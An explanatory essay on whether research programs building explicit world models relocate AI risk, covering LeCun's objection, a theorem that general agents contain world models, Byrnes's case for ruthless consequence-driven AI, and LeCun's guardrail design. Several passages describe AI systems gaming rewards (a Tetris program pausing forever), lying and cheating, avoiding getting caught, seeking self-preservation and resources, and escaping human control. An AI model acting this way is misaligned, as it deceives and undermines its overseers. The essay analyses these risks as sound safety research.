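# Do research programs that build explicit world models relocate AI risk?

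## What a world model is, and the objection that language models lack one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A robot might use one to predict where a cup will end up after a push from the left, or a program that operates a web browser might predict which page will load after a click. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, and neural-network researchers took up the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026).

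World models entered the debate about AI risk through an argument about language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Several well-known researchers argue that language models have no world model and therefore cannot plan. An inability to plan would seem to make them less dangerous, but other research programs are now trying to build the missing world model. Whether the risk shifts to the systems these programs build depends on what a world model contributes to a larger system.

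### How a planner uses a world model

An agent observes its environment, acts on it, and observes it again. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes two broad ways an agent can choose an action. One is a policy, which maps an observation directly to an action. In Zhu's fuller definition, the policy's input is the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task. Engineers can produce a policy by recording human operators and training a network to imitate them, and such a policy can act without predicting anything.

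The other way is to plan. A planner is a procedure that searches over possible actions, using a world model to predict the outcome of each. It needs a cost function, which scores the predicted outcomes and so determines what the planner aims at, and a planning horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts before choosing.

As an example, a robot cart starts at mark 0 on a straight rail. Its motor has three commands: push left, coast and push right. Planning two steps ahead gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible plans. The cart keeps rolling after a push, so a push in the first step moves it one mark in that step and another in the next. A world model that has learned this from earlier runs predicts the cart's final position under each plan. We then place a worker at mark 2 and score the nine predictions with two different cost functions.

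| Plan | Predicted position | Cost A: distance to the worker | Cost B: the same distance with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | −3 | 5 | −5 |
| left, coast | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| left, right | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| coast, left | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| coast, coast | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| coast, right | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| right, left | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| right, coast | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest cost. Under cost A, which might suit a cart that delivers tools, that plan is "right, coast", and the cart goes to the worker. Under cost B, it is "left, left", and the cart gets as far from the worker as it can. The world model is identical in both cases. Only a minus sign in the cost function differs, so inspecting the world model alone would not reveal whether the cart would approach the worker or move away.

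Cost A is also flawed because it scores position but not speed, so the cart is still rolling when it reaches the worker. A better world model would not fix this, because the prediction was correct and the error was in the cost function.

The world model can be wrong too. Suppose a spring bumper stands at mark −1, and the cart never reached it during training. The model still predicts −3 for "left, left", but the cart would actually bounce back toward the worker. Under cost B the planner picks this plan because the false prediction has the best score. Researchers call this model exploitation, which means that a planner chooses actions that look good only because the world model predicts their results wrongly.

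Real planners cannot list every plan. Three actions over ten steps give 59,049 plans, and over twenty steps about 3.5 billion, so a planner has to sample candidates or use some other optimization method. Many also work on latent states, the lists of numbers into which a network compresses observations. In Zhu's version of a goal-reaching task, the planner looks for actions *a*₁ to *a*ₕ that

minimize the expected value of dist(*z*ₕ, *z*goal),

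where *h* is the horizon, *z*ₕ is the latent state that the world model predicts after *h* steps, and *z*goal is the latent state of the desired outcome. The agent then usually carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Frequent replanning corrects some of the errors that would otherwise pile up over a long prediction.

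The horizon affects safety as well as accuracy. The cart's battery is irrelevant over two steps, but over ten thousand, a cart that seeks the worker and a cart that avoids him both do better if the battery stays charged and nobody switches the motor off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, to serve many different final goals.

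### Explicit and implicit world models

The cart's world model is explicit, meaning that it is a separate component that a planner or a person can query. An engineer could print the table above without moving the cart. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge of an environment encoded in a system's behavior or weights rather than in a separate component. A policy that reliably brakes before the bumper encodes some of this knowledge, but nobody can query it for a forecast.

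Zhu explains how a language model might acquire an implicit world model. Write out an agent's history as text, in the order task, observation, action, observation, action. A network that learns to predict this text must learn two things, because the probability of an action and its result splits into two factors:

*p*(action, next observation | history) = *p*(action | history) × *p*(next observation | history, action).

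The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. One network learns both from one training objective. Ordinary text contains a looser form of the same pattern wherever it describes what a person did and what happened next. As evidence that something like this happens, Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the game. Zhu also gives the main reason for caution, which is that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions when the action is unfamiliar or the horizon is long.

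The line between explicit and implicit world models is not always sharp. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, a robot-control model that learns to predict video and actions together but can produce actions at run time without generating future frames. It performs competitively with systems that do generate them. Learning to predict video may have shaped the network during training, even if the model no longer predicts video at run time.

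Laboratories have placed different bets here. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI expected a world model to form inside a network given enough varied data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted a new architecture. (There is also a theorem to the effect that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model of some kind.)

### Three products under one name

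LeCun himself told a podcast that "world model" is becoming a buzzword, as AP reported in June 2026. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. Developers sell at least three different things under that name.

**Predictors used for planning**, like the cart's model, take a state and a proposed action and return a predicted next state. Many of the systems LeCun favors are of this kind. They use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network trained to predict latent states instead of pixels or words.

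**Generators of explorable scenes** produce an environment for a person or a program to move through. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates video frame by frame in response to a user's commands. Marble, from World Labs, turns text, images or video into a three-dimensional environment, including surfaces that a physics engine can use. World Labs distinguishes "renderers", whose output only needs to look right, from "simulators", which also need accurate geometry and physics. A rendered city may look flawless from a drone but have errors in its geometry that become apparent when someone tries to drive through it.

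**Text models that predict how software will respond** help language-model agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Given a description of a web page and a proposed click, such a model predicts the next page, so the agent can compare options before acting. Zhu lists WebDreamer and WebWorld among the examples. The explicit world model in these systems is itself a language model, so "language models versus world models" is a misleading way to divide the field.

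World Labs also has a category called "planners", which covers any system that outputs actions, including robot models that map images and instructions directly to movements. Those robot models are policies in the vocabulary above, because they don't have to search over predicted outcomes.

A good predictor can also exist without being part of an agent. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the example of GraphCast, which forecasts the weather by repeatedly predicting the next state of the global atmosphere. GraphCast has no interventions to choose among and no goal. In the laboratory's scheme, as in the cart example, a simulator predicts how states evolve, while a planner determines which future to pursue.

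### The objection

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of planning with language models. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In April 2026 he told an audience that almost no current agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called acting without such predictions a very bad approach and added that "it might be dangerous".

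In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) define a world model as a function from a state and an action to the next state. LeCun says that a pure language model lacks this kind of prediction and also lacks search, meaning that it does not produce an output by optimizing over possible outcomes. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he does not count these as pure language models. This is a sizable concession, since the objection then applies in full only to a language model without such additions.

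A chatbot can describe the consequences of an action when asked, but LeCun argues that it does so by reproducing patterns from its training text, without simulating the world, according to an interview summary by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步* (2026). In his view, a model reasoning step by step compares which passage sounds more like a good plan, rather than what would happen if someone carried the plan out. In the article's example, quite a few language models were asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 meters away and recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

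Developers can train a model to avoid a failure like that, but LeCun argues in *Learning Abstractions* that they can do so only for common questions, and that an endless number of uncommon ones remain. This claim can be tested. If he is right, a language model's predictions should get much worse in situations unlike anything in its training text. If they stay accurate, it is hard to say what the objection that the model has learned "mere patterns" still means.

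Most of Yann LeCun's examples are physical. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice while fully self-driving cars still do not exist, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also acknowledged that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. This exception matters a great deal for risk, because an agent that predicts software well but physical objects badly could still do a good deal of damage through software.

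Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025) that the reasoning failures of language models are one part of a deeper problem, their failure to form robust models of the world. He opened with an AI-generated video of a chess game in which a player reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways over several squares. In an earlier post, he objected to systems that substitute correlation for "factual, structured, interrogable representations of the world". He also told Marketplace (2025) that world models are key to artificial general intelligence.

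Marcus asks for a structured representation that someone can interrogate, and LeCun asks for a predictor of what actions will cause. A model can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The cart's model would satisfy LeCun's definition even if it consisted only of unreadable weights, as long as it forecast positions correctly.

Both men see risks in language-model agents. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), Marcus wrote that the current generation "simply cannot be trusted" and compared it to a car with defective brakes. LeCun's phrase "might be dangerous" expresses a similar worry about accidents. But The Indian Express reported in January 2026, in *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*, that the idea of an AI takeover does not trouble him and that he considers control of AI by a handful of companies the biggest danger.

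The missing-world-model objection is the claim that language models cannot become dangerous agents because they lack a world model to plan with. Dangerous agency means the capacity to pursue a goal across many steps and domains, against resistance, with the means to do large-scale harm. The objection is therefore narrower than the claim that language models are safe. LeCun argues for the premise more directly than for the conclusion, and Marcus argues only for a version of the premise. The relocation claim is that, if the whole objection is right, dangerous agency will arise in the programs that build explicit world models.

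## What follows if the objection is right

If the missing-world-model objection is right, language models cannot become dangerous agents. Concluding that the danger now lies with whoever is building world models requires five premises, and the objection supplies only the first two.

1. Dangerous agency requires a world model to plan with.
2. Language models lack such a model, and more training will not give them one.
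3. The programs that build explicit world models will produce one that stays accurate across many domains and over long horizons.
4. Somebody will join that model to a planner, a harmful or badly specified goal, and the means to act on a large scale.
5. No other kind of system will get there first.

The claim that there is no danger without a world model makes a world model necessary for dangerous agency. It is easily confused with the claim that there is danger wherever there is a world model, which would make a world model sufficient. The cart on its rail shows the difference. The planner needed its nine predictions to steer the cart to the worker, but the same predictions would have put nobody at risk if they had only been written down.

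The objection also gives no reason to think that the total risk stays the same. Someone who accepts it should worry less about language models. Whether they should worry more about anything else depends on premises 3 to 5, which need their own evidence.

Premise 2 is already somewhat hard to defend. LeCun's concession about systems that search over candidate answers means the premise has to cover both the language model and whatever developers add to it.

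Premise 3 is an engineering forecast. A model that predicts the next few seconds of a robot arm's movement counts as a world model but falls far short of this premise. Premise 4 is about what people will choose to build. Companies have an obvious reason to attach planners to world models, since a robot that can plan is worth more than one that can't, but adding a planner doesn't by itself give a system a dangerous goal or wide access to the world. Premise 5 fails if agents without any explicit world model become capable first. How plausible that is depends on what premise 1 means.

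### Three readings of "requires a world model"

On the competence reading, a system needs accurate predictive knowledge of its environment to succeed at long tasks, but its world model can be implicit. Danger would then arise wherever this kind of competence does, and a system's architecture would be a poor guide to its risk. If a language-model agent can complete long tasks in unfamiliar settings, that performance shows it has this knowledge, and the objection no longer applies to it.

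On the goal reading, a system without a world model cannot pursue goals, because pursuing a goal means choosing actions for their consequences. A chatbot would only be reacting, however fluent it sounds. Danger would then arise wherever something selects actions by their consequences. That includes planners and arguably policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Such a policy might predict nothing at run time, but its training has already selected actions by their results. This reading is too strong as it stands, because a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting anything.

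On the component reading, the world model has to be a separate part that a planner queries. Only this reading makes the danger inherent in the explicit programs. Marcus comes close to this reading when he asks for a structured representation that someone can interrogate.

Most of the evidence for the objection supports the competence reading at best. A model that recommends walking to the car wash has predicted badly, but that mistake is not evidence about whether a good predictor must be a separate component. The relocation claim holds only if the component reading is right or there is some independent reason to expect explicit models to become good enough first.

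### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment encoded in its choices, no matter how engineers built or trained it. This result bears directly on the component reading.

The proof concerns a simplified world, a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* depends only on *s* and *a*, and it never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.

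The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a given state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth, *n*. They also allow either-or goals. In their example, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

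The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it only has to satisfy

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × probability that the best possible agent succeeds,

where *δ* is the failure rate. This is the bound on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. With *δ* = 0.1, the agent does at least 90 percent as well as anything could.

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose the cart's rail is greasy, so that a push right from a standstill at mark 0 gets the cart moving with probability 0.7. An outsider who doesn't know this number asks the cart to return to mark 0 and push right, ten times over. With its very first action, the cart must commit to one of two outcomes, either that at most *r* of the ten pushes work or that more than *r* do. It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs.

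A capable agent picks the likelier option. At *r* = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so the agent picks that. At *r* = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so it switches. Only a push that works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time would produce a switch there. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, a switch between 69 and 70 narrows the range to about 69.4 to 70.4 percent. The outsider has measured how slippery the rail is without touching it or looking inside the agent. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of transition probabilities, which is a world model.

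A less reliable agent blurs the switch. With a failure rate of 0.4, the cart may choose wrongly at *r* = 7, because the worse option's 0.38 is still more than 60 percent of the better option's 0.62. Richens and colleagues show that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ),

where *P* is the true transition probability. Some values give a feel for the formula.

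| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate *δ* | True probability *P* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it has some success on deep enough goals. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 1,001 must have about as good a model as one that does 90 percent as well as possible on goals of depth 101. The last row is less reassuring because the permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be quite capable and still have a model that leaves out an accident that happens one time in a hundred.

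The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that this is not an artifact of their method. An agent can be optimal at every goal it has to reach in the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Roughly, it has to know which action works best but not how well that action works. The strongest form of the goal reading is therefore false, because an agent can pursue one-step goals without a world model. This only slightly weakens the objection, however, because dangerous agency by definition takes many steps.

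Real agents tend to be good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, their agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

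### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes and always sees the full state. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, and no agent on the internet sees the state of every server it deals with. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The theorem for randomizing agents requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent can achieve a rate of one half by guessing. If the cart flips a coin between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*", it succeeds exactly half the time whatever the rail is like. No option succeeds more than 100% of the time, so the cart always does at least half as well as possible, yet its choices carry no information about the rail. Below a failure rate of one half, coin-flipping is no longer good enough, and the agent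 has to lean toward the likelier option. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the bound loosens without limit as the failure rate approaches one half.

Cifuentes also weakened the generality requirement. The original theorem requires competence at all goals of depth *n*, though its proof uses only a few, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with *n*. The new version requires competence only at goals that combine two alternatives, whose number grows singly exponentially.

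### What the theorem leaves of the component reading

The component reading depends on the inference that a system with no separate world model has no world model at all. In the theorem's setting, that inference is invalid for any agent that is general enough. If engineers train a policy with no predictive component and it can achieve a wide range of long-horizon goals, it has still learned an implicit world model.

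A defender of the component reading can still argue that no such policy will ever become that general, perhaps because learning without a separate model takes far too much data. That position is respectable, but it is a claim about efficiency and needs its own evidence. Richens and colleagues take their result partly as an argument for explicit models. They suggest that if an agent has to learn a world model either way, engineers might as well tackle the problem directly.

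The theorem shows that a language-model agent that met the regret bound would have to contain an accurate world model. It does not show that any actual language model contains one, and fluent answers about the world do not establish that an agent meets the bound. A skeptic can even use the theorem to argue that if language models lack accurate predictions, they cannot be general agents over long horizons, which is what LeCun maintains.

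The result has two further limits. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A program that achieves long-horizon goals on computer networks must have a model of those networks, but it could still be useless in a kitchen. This second limit offers little reassurance about risk, since a program could do a lot of harm through computer networks alone.

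### Why a successor might be more dangerous

None of this makes explicit world models safe. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the strongest case that a successor to language models would be less safe than they are. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts a shift to what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a yet-to-be-invented system that learns a world model, plans with it, and learns from rewards which outcomes to seek. He thinks its safety properties would resemble those of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, more than those of a language model.

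In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) asks where a system's competence comes from. Random outputs almost never add up to a skillful plan, so something must explain why a capable system produces the right ones. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates people who already know what to do, or it selects actions because of their consequences.

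In his view, language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a network learns which word comes next in a given context and then outputs that word in similar contexts. People don't learn to speak this way, because the brain has to connect hearing a word with moving the mouth to say it. People also copy others only when they want to. A pretrained network doesn't choose what to copy, so it picks up ordinary human decency from the text along with the skills.

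A system that chooses actions by their consequences gets no such inheritance. Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed stand in a line and come away with ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that standing in the line leads to ice cream, which is useful if the observer wants ice cream but creates no wish to fit in and no concern for Ahmed. A planner that learns about people in this way treats them as another mechanism in its environment. If it is told that human happiness is good, it considers forcibly drugging people as a possible plan, and if it is penalized for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

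Small systems provide some evidence for this. Byrnes cites a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. He also admits that today's reinforcement learning works well only in certain settings, such as chess and Pac-Man, so the powerful version he fears does not exist yet. He takes the human brain as proof that it could exist, because in his account the brain runs on reinforcement learning and planning.

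The brain is the best counterexample to any simple version of Byrnes's argument, since most people are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this, but he thinks evolution built kindness and norm-following into the brain's reward system, and that nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent for a machine. He therefore concludes that ruthlessness is the default unless somebody invents a technique that prevents it.

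Byrnes (2025) defends what amounts to a strong form of the relocation claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. He writes that the most dangerous AI research is the search for a more powerful successor to language models, and he expects that successor to need surprisingly little computing power. He complains that campaigns against language models give cover to the people doing this research, because they can say that they dislike language models too. But one of the central premises is his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he says outright that he will not argue for it in the essay.

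Byrnes also locates the danger slightly differently from the relocation claim, in the selection of actions by their consequences. A better world model makes that selection more powerful, just as it let the cart reach either goal, but a company that sells explorable three-dimensional scenes has not built such selection into its product. By Byrnes's reasoning, the label "world model" is therefore a poor guide to which programs deserve attention.

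### Reinforcement learning pushes language models the same way

The obvious reply is that language models no longer learn only by imitation. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards successful attempts, for example because a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. If this selection by consequences is what makes a system dangerous, language models are already moving in the same direction, which leaves less risk for world-model programs to relocate.

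Byrnes grants part of this in *Foom & Doom 2*. He divides a model's good behavior into behavior that stays good and behavior that would turn bad given the opportunity. The two look identical to a human rater, so training on human ratings cannot separate them. He argues that rewarding success, however it is achieved, increases the second kind at the expense of the first. He cites users' reports that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

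He thinks the effect is small so far, and he illustrates this with numbers he calls a guess. A network with random weights might produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining the probability might be 0.1 percent, after training on human ratings 1 percent, and after training on verifiable rewards 30 percent. The last two stages raise the probability by a factor of 300, or about 8 doublings. Pretraining raises it by a factor of 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings. On these figures, pretraining, which is imitation, accounts for about 95 percent of the doublings.

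In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes added that the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning is a misleading measure. A long attempt at a task may yield only one piece of information, whether it succeeded, while pretraining supplies a correction at every word. He cited a paper which found that models trained with reinforcement learning rarely reach an answer that the original model would not have found in a thousand attempts. But he said that he doesn't work at a lab and doesn't know how far to trust research done outside the labs.

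This is a weak spot in his case. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older measurements may soon become irrelevant. Counting doublings can also mislead, because the doublings that take a model from occasional to regular success may be few, but they turn a text predictor into a usable agent.

In his fallback argument, Byrnes says that if language models stay mainly imitative, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and somebody will eventually build something else that can. If developers do push language models further, he says, they will do it by having the models rewrite their own knowledge over long periods, which requires some way to choose which new ideas to keep. He argues that choosing by results gradually makes the system ruthless, but that if the choice doesn't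 depend on results, errors pile up and the system gets worse.

The same commenter raised a good objection to this. People invent new fields of knowledge and judge ideas by their results without becoming ruthless, because they keep their social instincts. A model that imitates people closely enough might keep something similar while it learns. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study but not the learning in between. Either way, the argument doesn't settle whether the danger would come from a new paradigm or a modified language model, so it doesn't support premise 5.

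The outcome could also be a mixture of the two. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, evidently by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he wrote that a MuZero-like system would probably use language models as components and that weaker versions would come before the dangerous ones. He expects many existing safety methods to carry over, including training on human ratings and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). If he is right, there may be no clear point at which the danger moves from one field to another.

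### Five questions to put to every case

The risk therefore depends on how the whole system works, whatever its developers call it. Five questions help establish this, and each has a simple answer for the cart.

1. **What does the model predict?** The cart's model predicts positions on a rail. A model that predicts how software or people will respond can support far more dangerous plans, even if it is less accurate.

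2. **How far ahead does it predict?** The cart's planner looks two steps ahead, which is too short a horizon for its battery to matter.

3. **Does anything search over actions?** The cart's planner compares nine plans. Where nothing searches at run time, it is still worth asking whether reinforcement learning did the selecting beforehand.

4. **Who sets the goal?** An engineer wrote the cart's cost function. In other systems a user types in a request, or a network learns from rewards what to aim for, in which case the result may differ from what anyone intended.

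5. **What can the system act on?** The cart has one motor. With the same planner and the same flawed cost function, a system that controlled bank accounts or a fleet of trucks could do much greater harm.

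## LeCun's design for an autonomous agent and the dispute over its safety

A world model does not include goals, so anyone building an agent around one has to decide where the goals will come from. LeCun's June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it, plans by predicting, and acts on built-in drives instead of external rewards. LeCun calls the paper a vision, credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work, and expects that making the design work will probably take many years.

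The paper matters for the relocation claim because LeCun's design already combines a world model with a planner and a place for the planner's goals. The planner and its goals are a large part of what premise 4 requires.

### Seven modules and one decision

| Module | What it does | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a latent state | Learning |
| World model | Predicts the states that proposed actions would lead to | Learning |
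| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost | A search method, plus learned policies |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is at that moment | The designers, who fix it permanently |
| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Learning |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | The agent's own experience |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the current task | Learning, by a method LeCun leaves open |

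In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) cited everyday skills such as clearing a dinner table to show how far AI is from human ability. A robot built to his plan might have to carry a kitchen knife from the table to the sink with somebody standing in between.

The configurator sets the task by attaching a cost to every state in which the knife isn't in the sink. Perception encodes the camera images as a latent state, and the actor proposes a sequence of arm movements. The world model predicts the state after each movement. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores, and the actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. The comparison might look like this, with invented numbers.

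| Plan | Effort | Knife near a person | Task unfinished | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm straight across | 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| Go the long way round | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave the knife on the table | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot starts on the long way round. It uses model predictive control, so it plans again after the first movement or the first few. It stores the states and their costs in memory.

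LeCun wants all the modules to be differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in any movement would change the total cost. The actor can then adjust a plan to lower the cost, without trying movements at random. Where this fails, for example because the choices are all-or-nothing, he would use other search methods.

He calls this deliberate process Mode 2. It is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. The actor therefore trains a policy to reproduce the movements it found by planning. After enough practice, the robot can carry knives in Mode 1, where it uses the policy without running the world model or the cost module.

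### Where the goals are

The cost of a state *s* is the sum of two groups of terms,

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ *TC*ⱼ(*s*),

where the *IC* terms make up the intrinsic cost, the *TC* terms make up the critic (*TC* stands for "trainable cost"), and *u* and *v* are weights. Each term gives the agent one drive. LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include a low battery, excessive force on the robot's joints and dangerous heat. He also suggests social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, as well as curiosity. He insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, because an agent that could alter it might drift toward bad behavior.

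The critic exists because running the world model far into the future is expensive. It takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost at some later time, and learns to predict the second from the first. In the simplest version, training minimizes

( *IC*(*s* at time *τ* + *δ*) − *TC*(*s* at time *τ*) )²,

where *δ* is the delay. Suppose the robot is far from its charger with a fifth of its battery left. Nothing is wrong yet, so the intrinsic cost is low. If memory shows that such states usually ended with an empty battery an hour later, the critic assigns a high cost now. A planner that predicts only ten seconds ahead can therefore still head for states that pay off much later, so the planning horizon alone understates how far ahead such an agent effectively looks.

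The agent's goals are only partly fixed, because the configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so that the agent can concentrate on one subgoal at a time. LeCun wants adjustments to the intrinsic cost to be simple, since complex ones could make the drives, including any safety terms, hard to control. But he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals.

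### LeCun's argument that the design is safe

LeCun (2023) made the safety argument at more length in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023. He divided the agent's objectives into a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state, not just the last. Longer plans have several levels, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level plan is to reach an airport. That becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

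He contrasted this with language models, which he called uncontrollable. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 100 words and less than 1 percent for 500. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later words can't correct them, so it doesn't apply to a model that checks and revises its work.

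A better basis for the contrast is how developers make each kind of system behave. They train a language model on examples and ratings, then rely on good behavior carrying over to new situations. LeCun's planner would check its guardrails in each new situation. He thinks even a chatbot could work this way. It would plan an abstract version of its answer using cost functions for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model would then put it into words.

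LeCun also said that robots will not take over the world, and called the fear that they will a projection of human nature onto machines. He argued that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, even among humans. He expected to solve alignment through trial and error in sandboxed systems, alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. He compared designing objectives to lawmaking, which people have long practiced. He said that if bad people got hold of a powerful AI, the "Good Guys' AI police" would be better.

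LeCun has kept to this position since. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design and said that language models depend on fine-tuning instead. In August 2025, after the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of his own. He proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports that he considers two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy. He also wanted many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes his examples of not running people over and not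 swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

His company, AMI Labs, has adopted the same aim. *Real World. Real Intelligence* lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties of the systems the company wants to build, and a version of the text in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence* adds that agents will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss".

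LeCun is right that a planner of this kind only minimizes its costs. But the cart on its rail also only minimized its costs, even when a minus sign sent it away from the worker. The safety argument therefore depends on whether designers can write costs that capture what they mean, and LeCun listed learning cost modules among the "problems to solve" in his MIT slides.

A guardrail's effect also depends on how it enters the calculation. In the 2022 paper the costs are added together, so a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh a guardrail. Suppose the long way round is blocked and the configurator triples the weight on finishing the task. Leaving the knife now has a cost of 30, and swinging it past the person still has a cost of 21, so the robot swings it. The phrase "subject to guardrails" suggests a stricter rule that would discard any plan predicted to break one. That rule would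 prevent the swing in this example, as long as the system recognizes a violation when it predicts one.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Steven Byrnes published a detailed objection, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, in May 2023, two months before the MIT talk. He grants that the architecture might lead to powerful AI and that a kind and controllable version is at least possible, but says nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. He argues that an agent built from LeCun's brief suggestions would probably try to escape human control.

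He starts with three drives that LeCun mentions. Hunger could be a cost that rises as the battery runs down. If the world model predicts that people may not recharge the robot, plans to flatter the owner or to secure electricity without anyone's permission will score better than plans that rely on people. Pain leads to the same result, because people might damage the robot or fail to protect it. So does curiosity, because people might not give it enough new things to explore.

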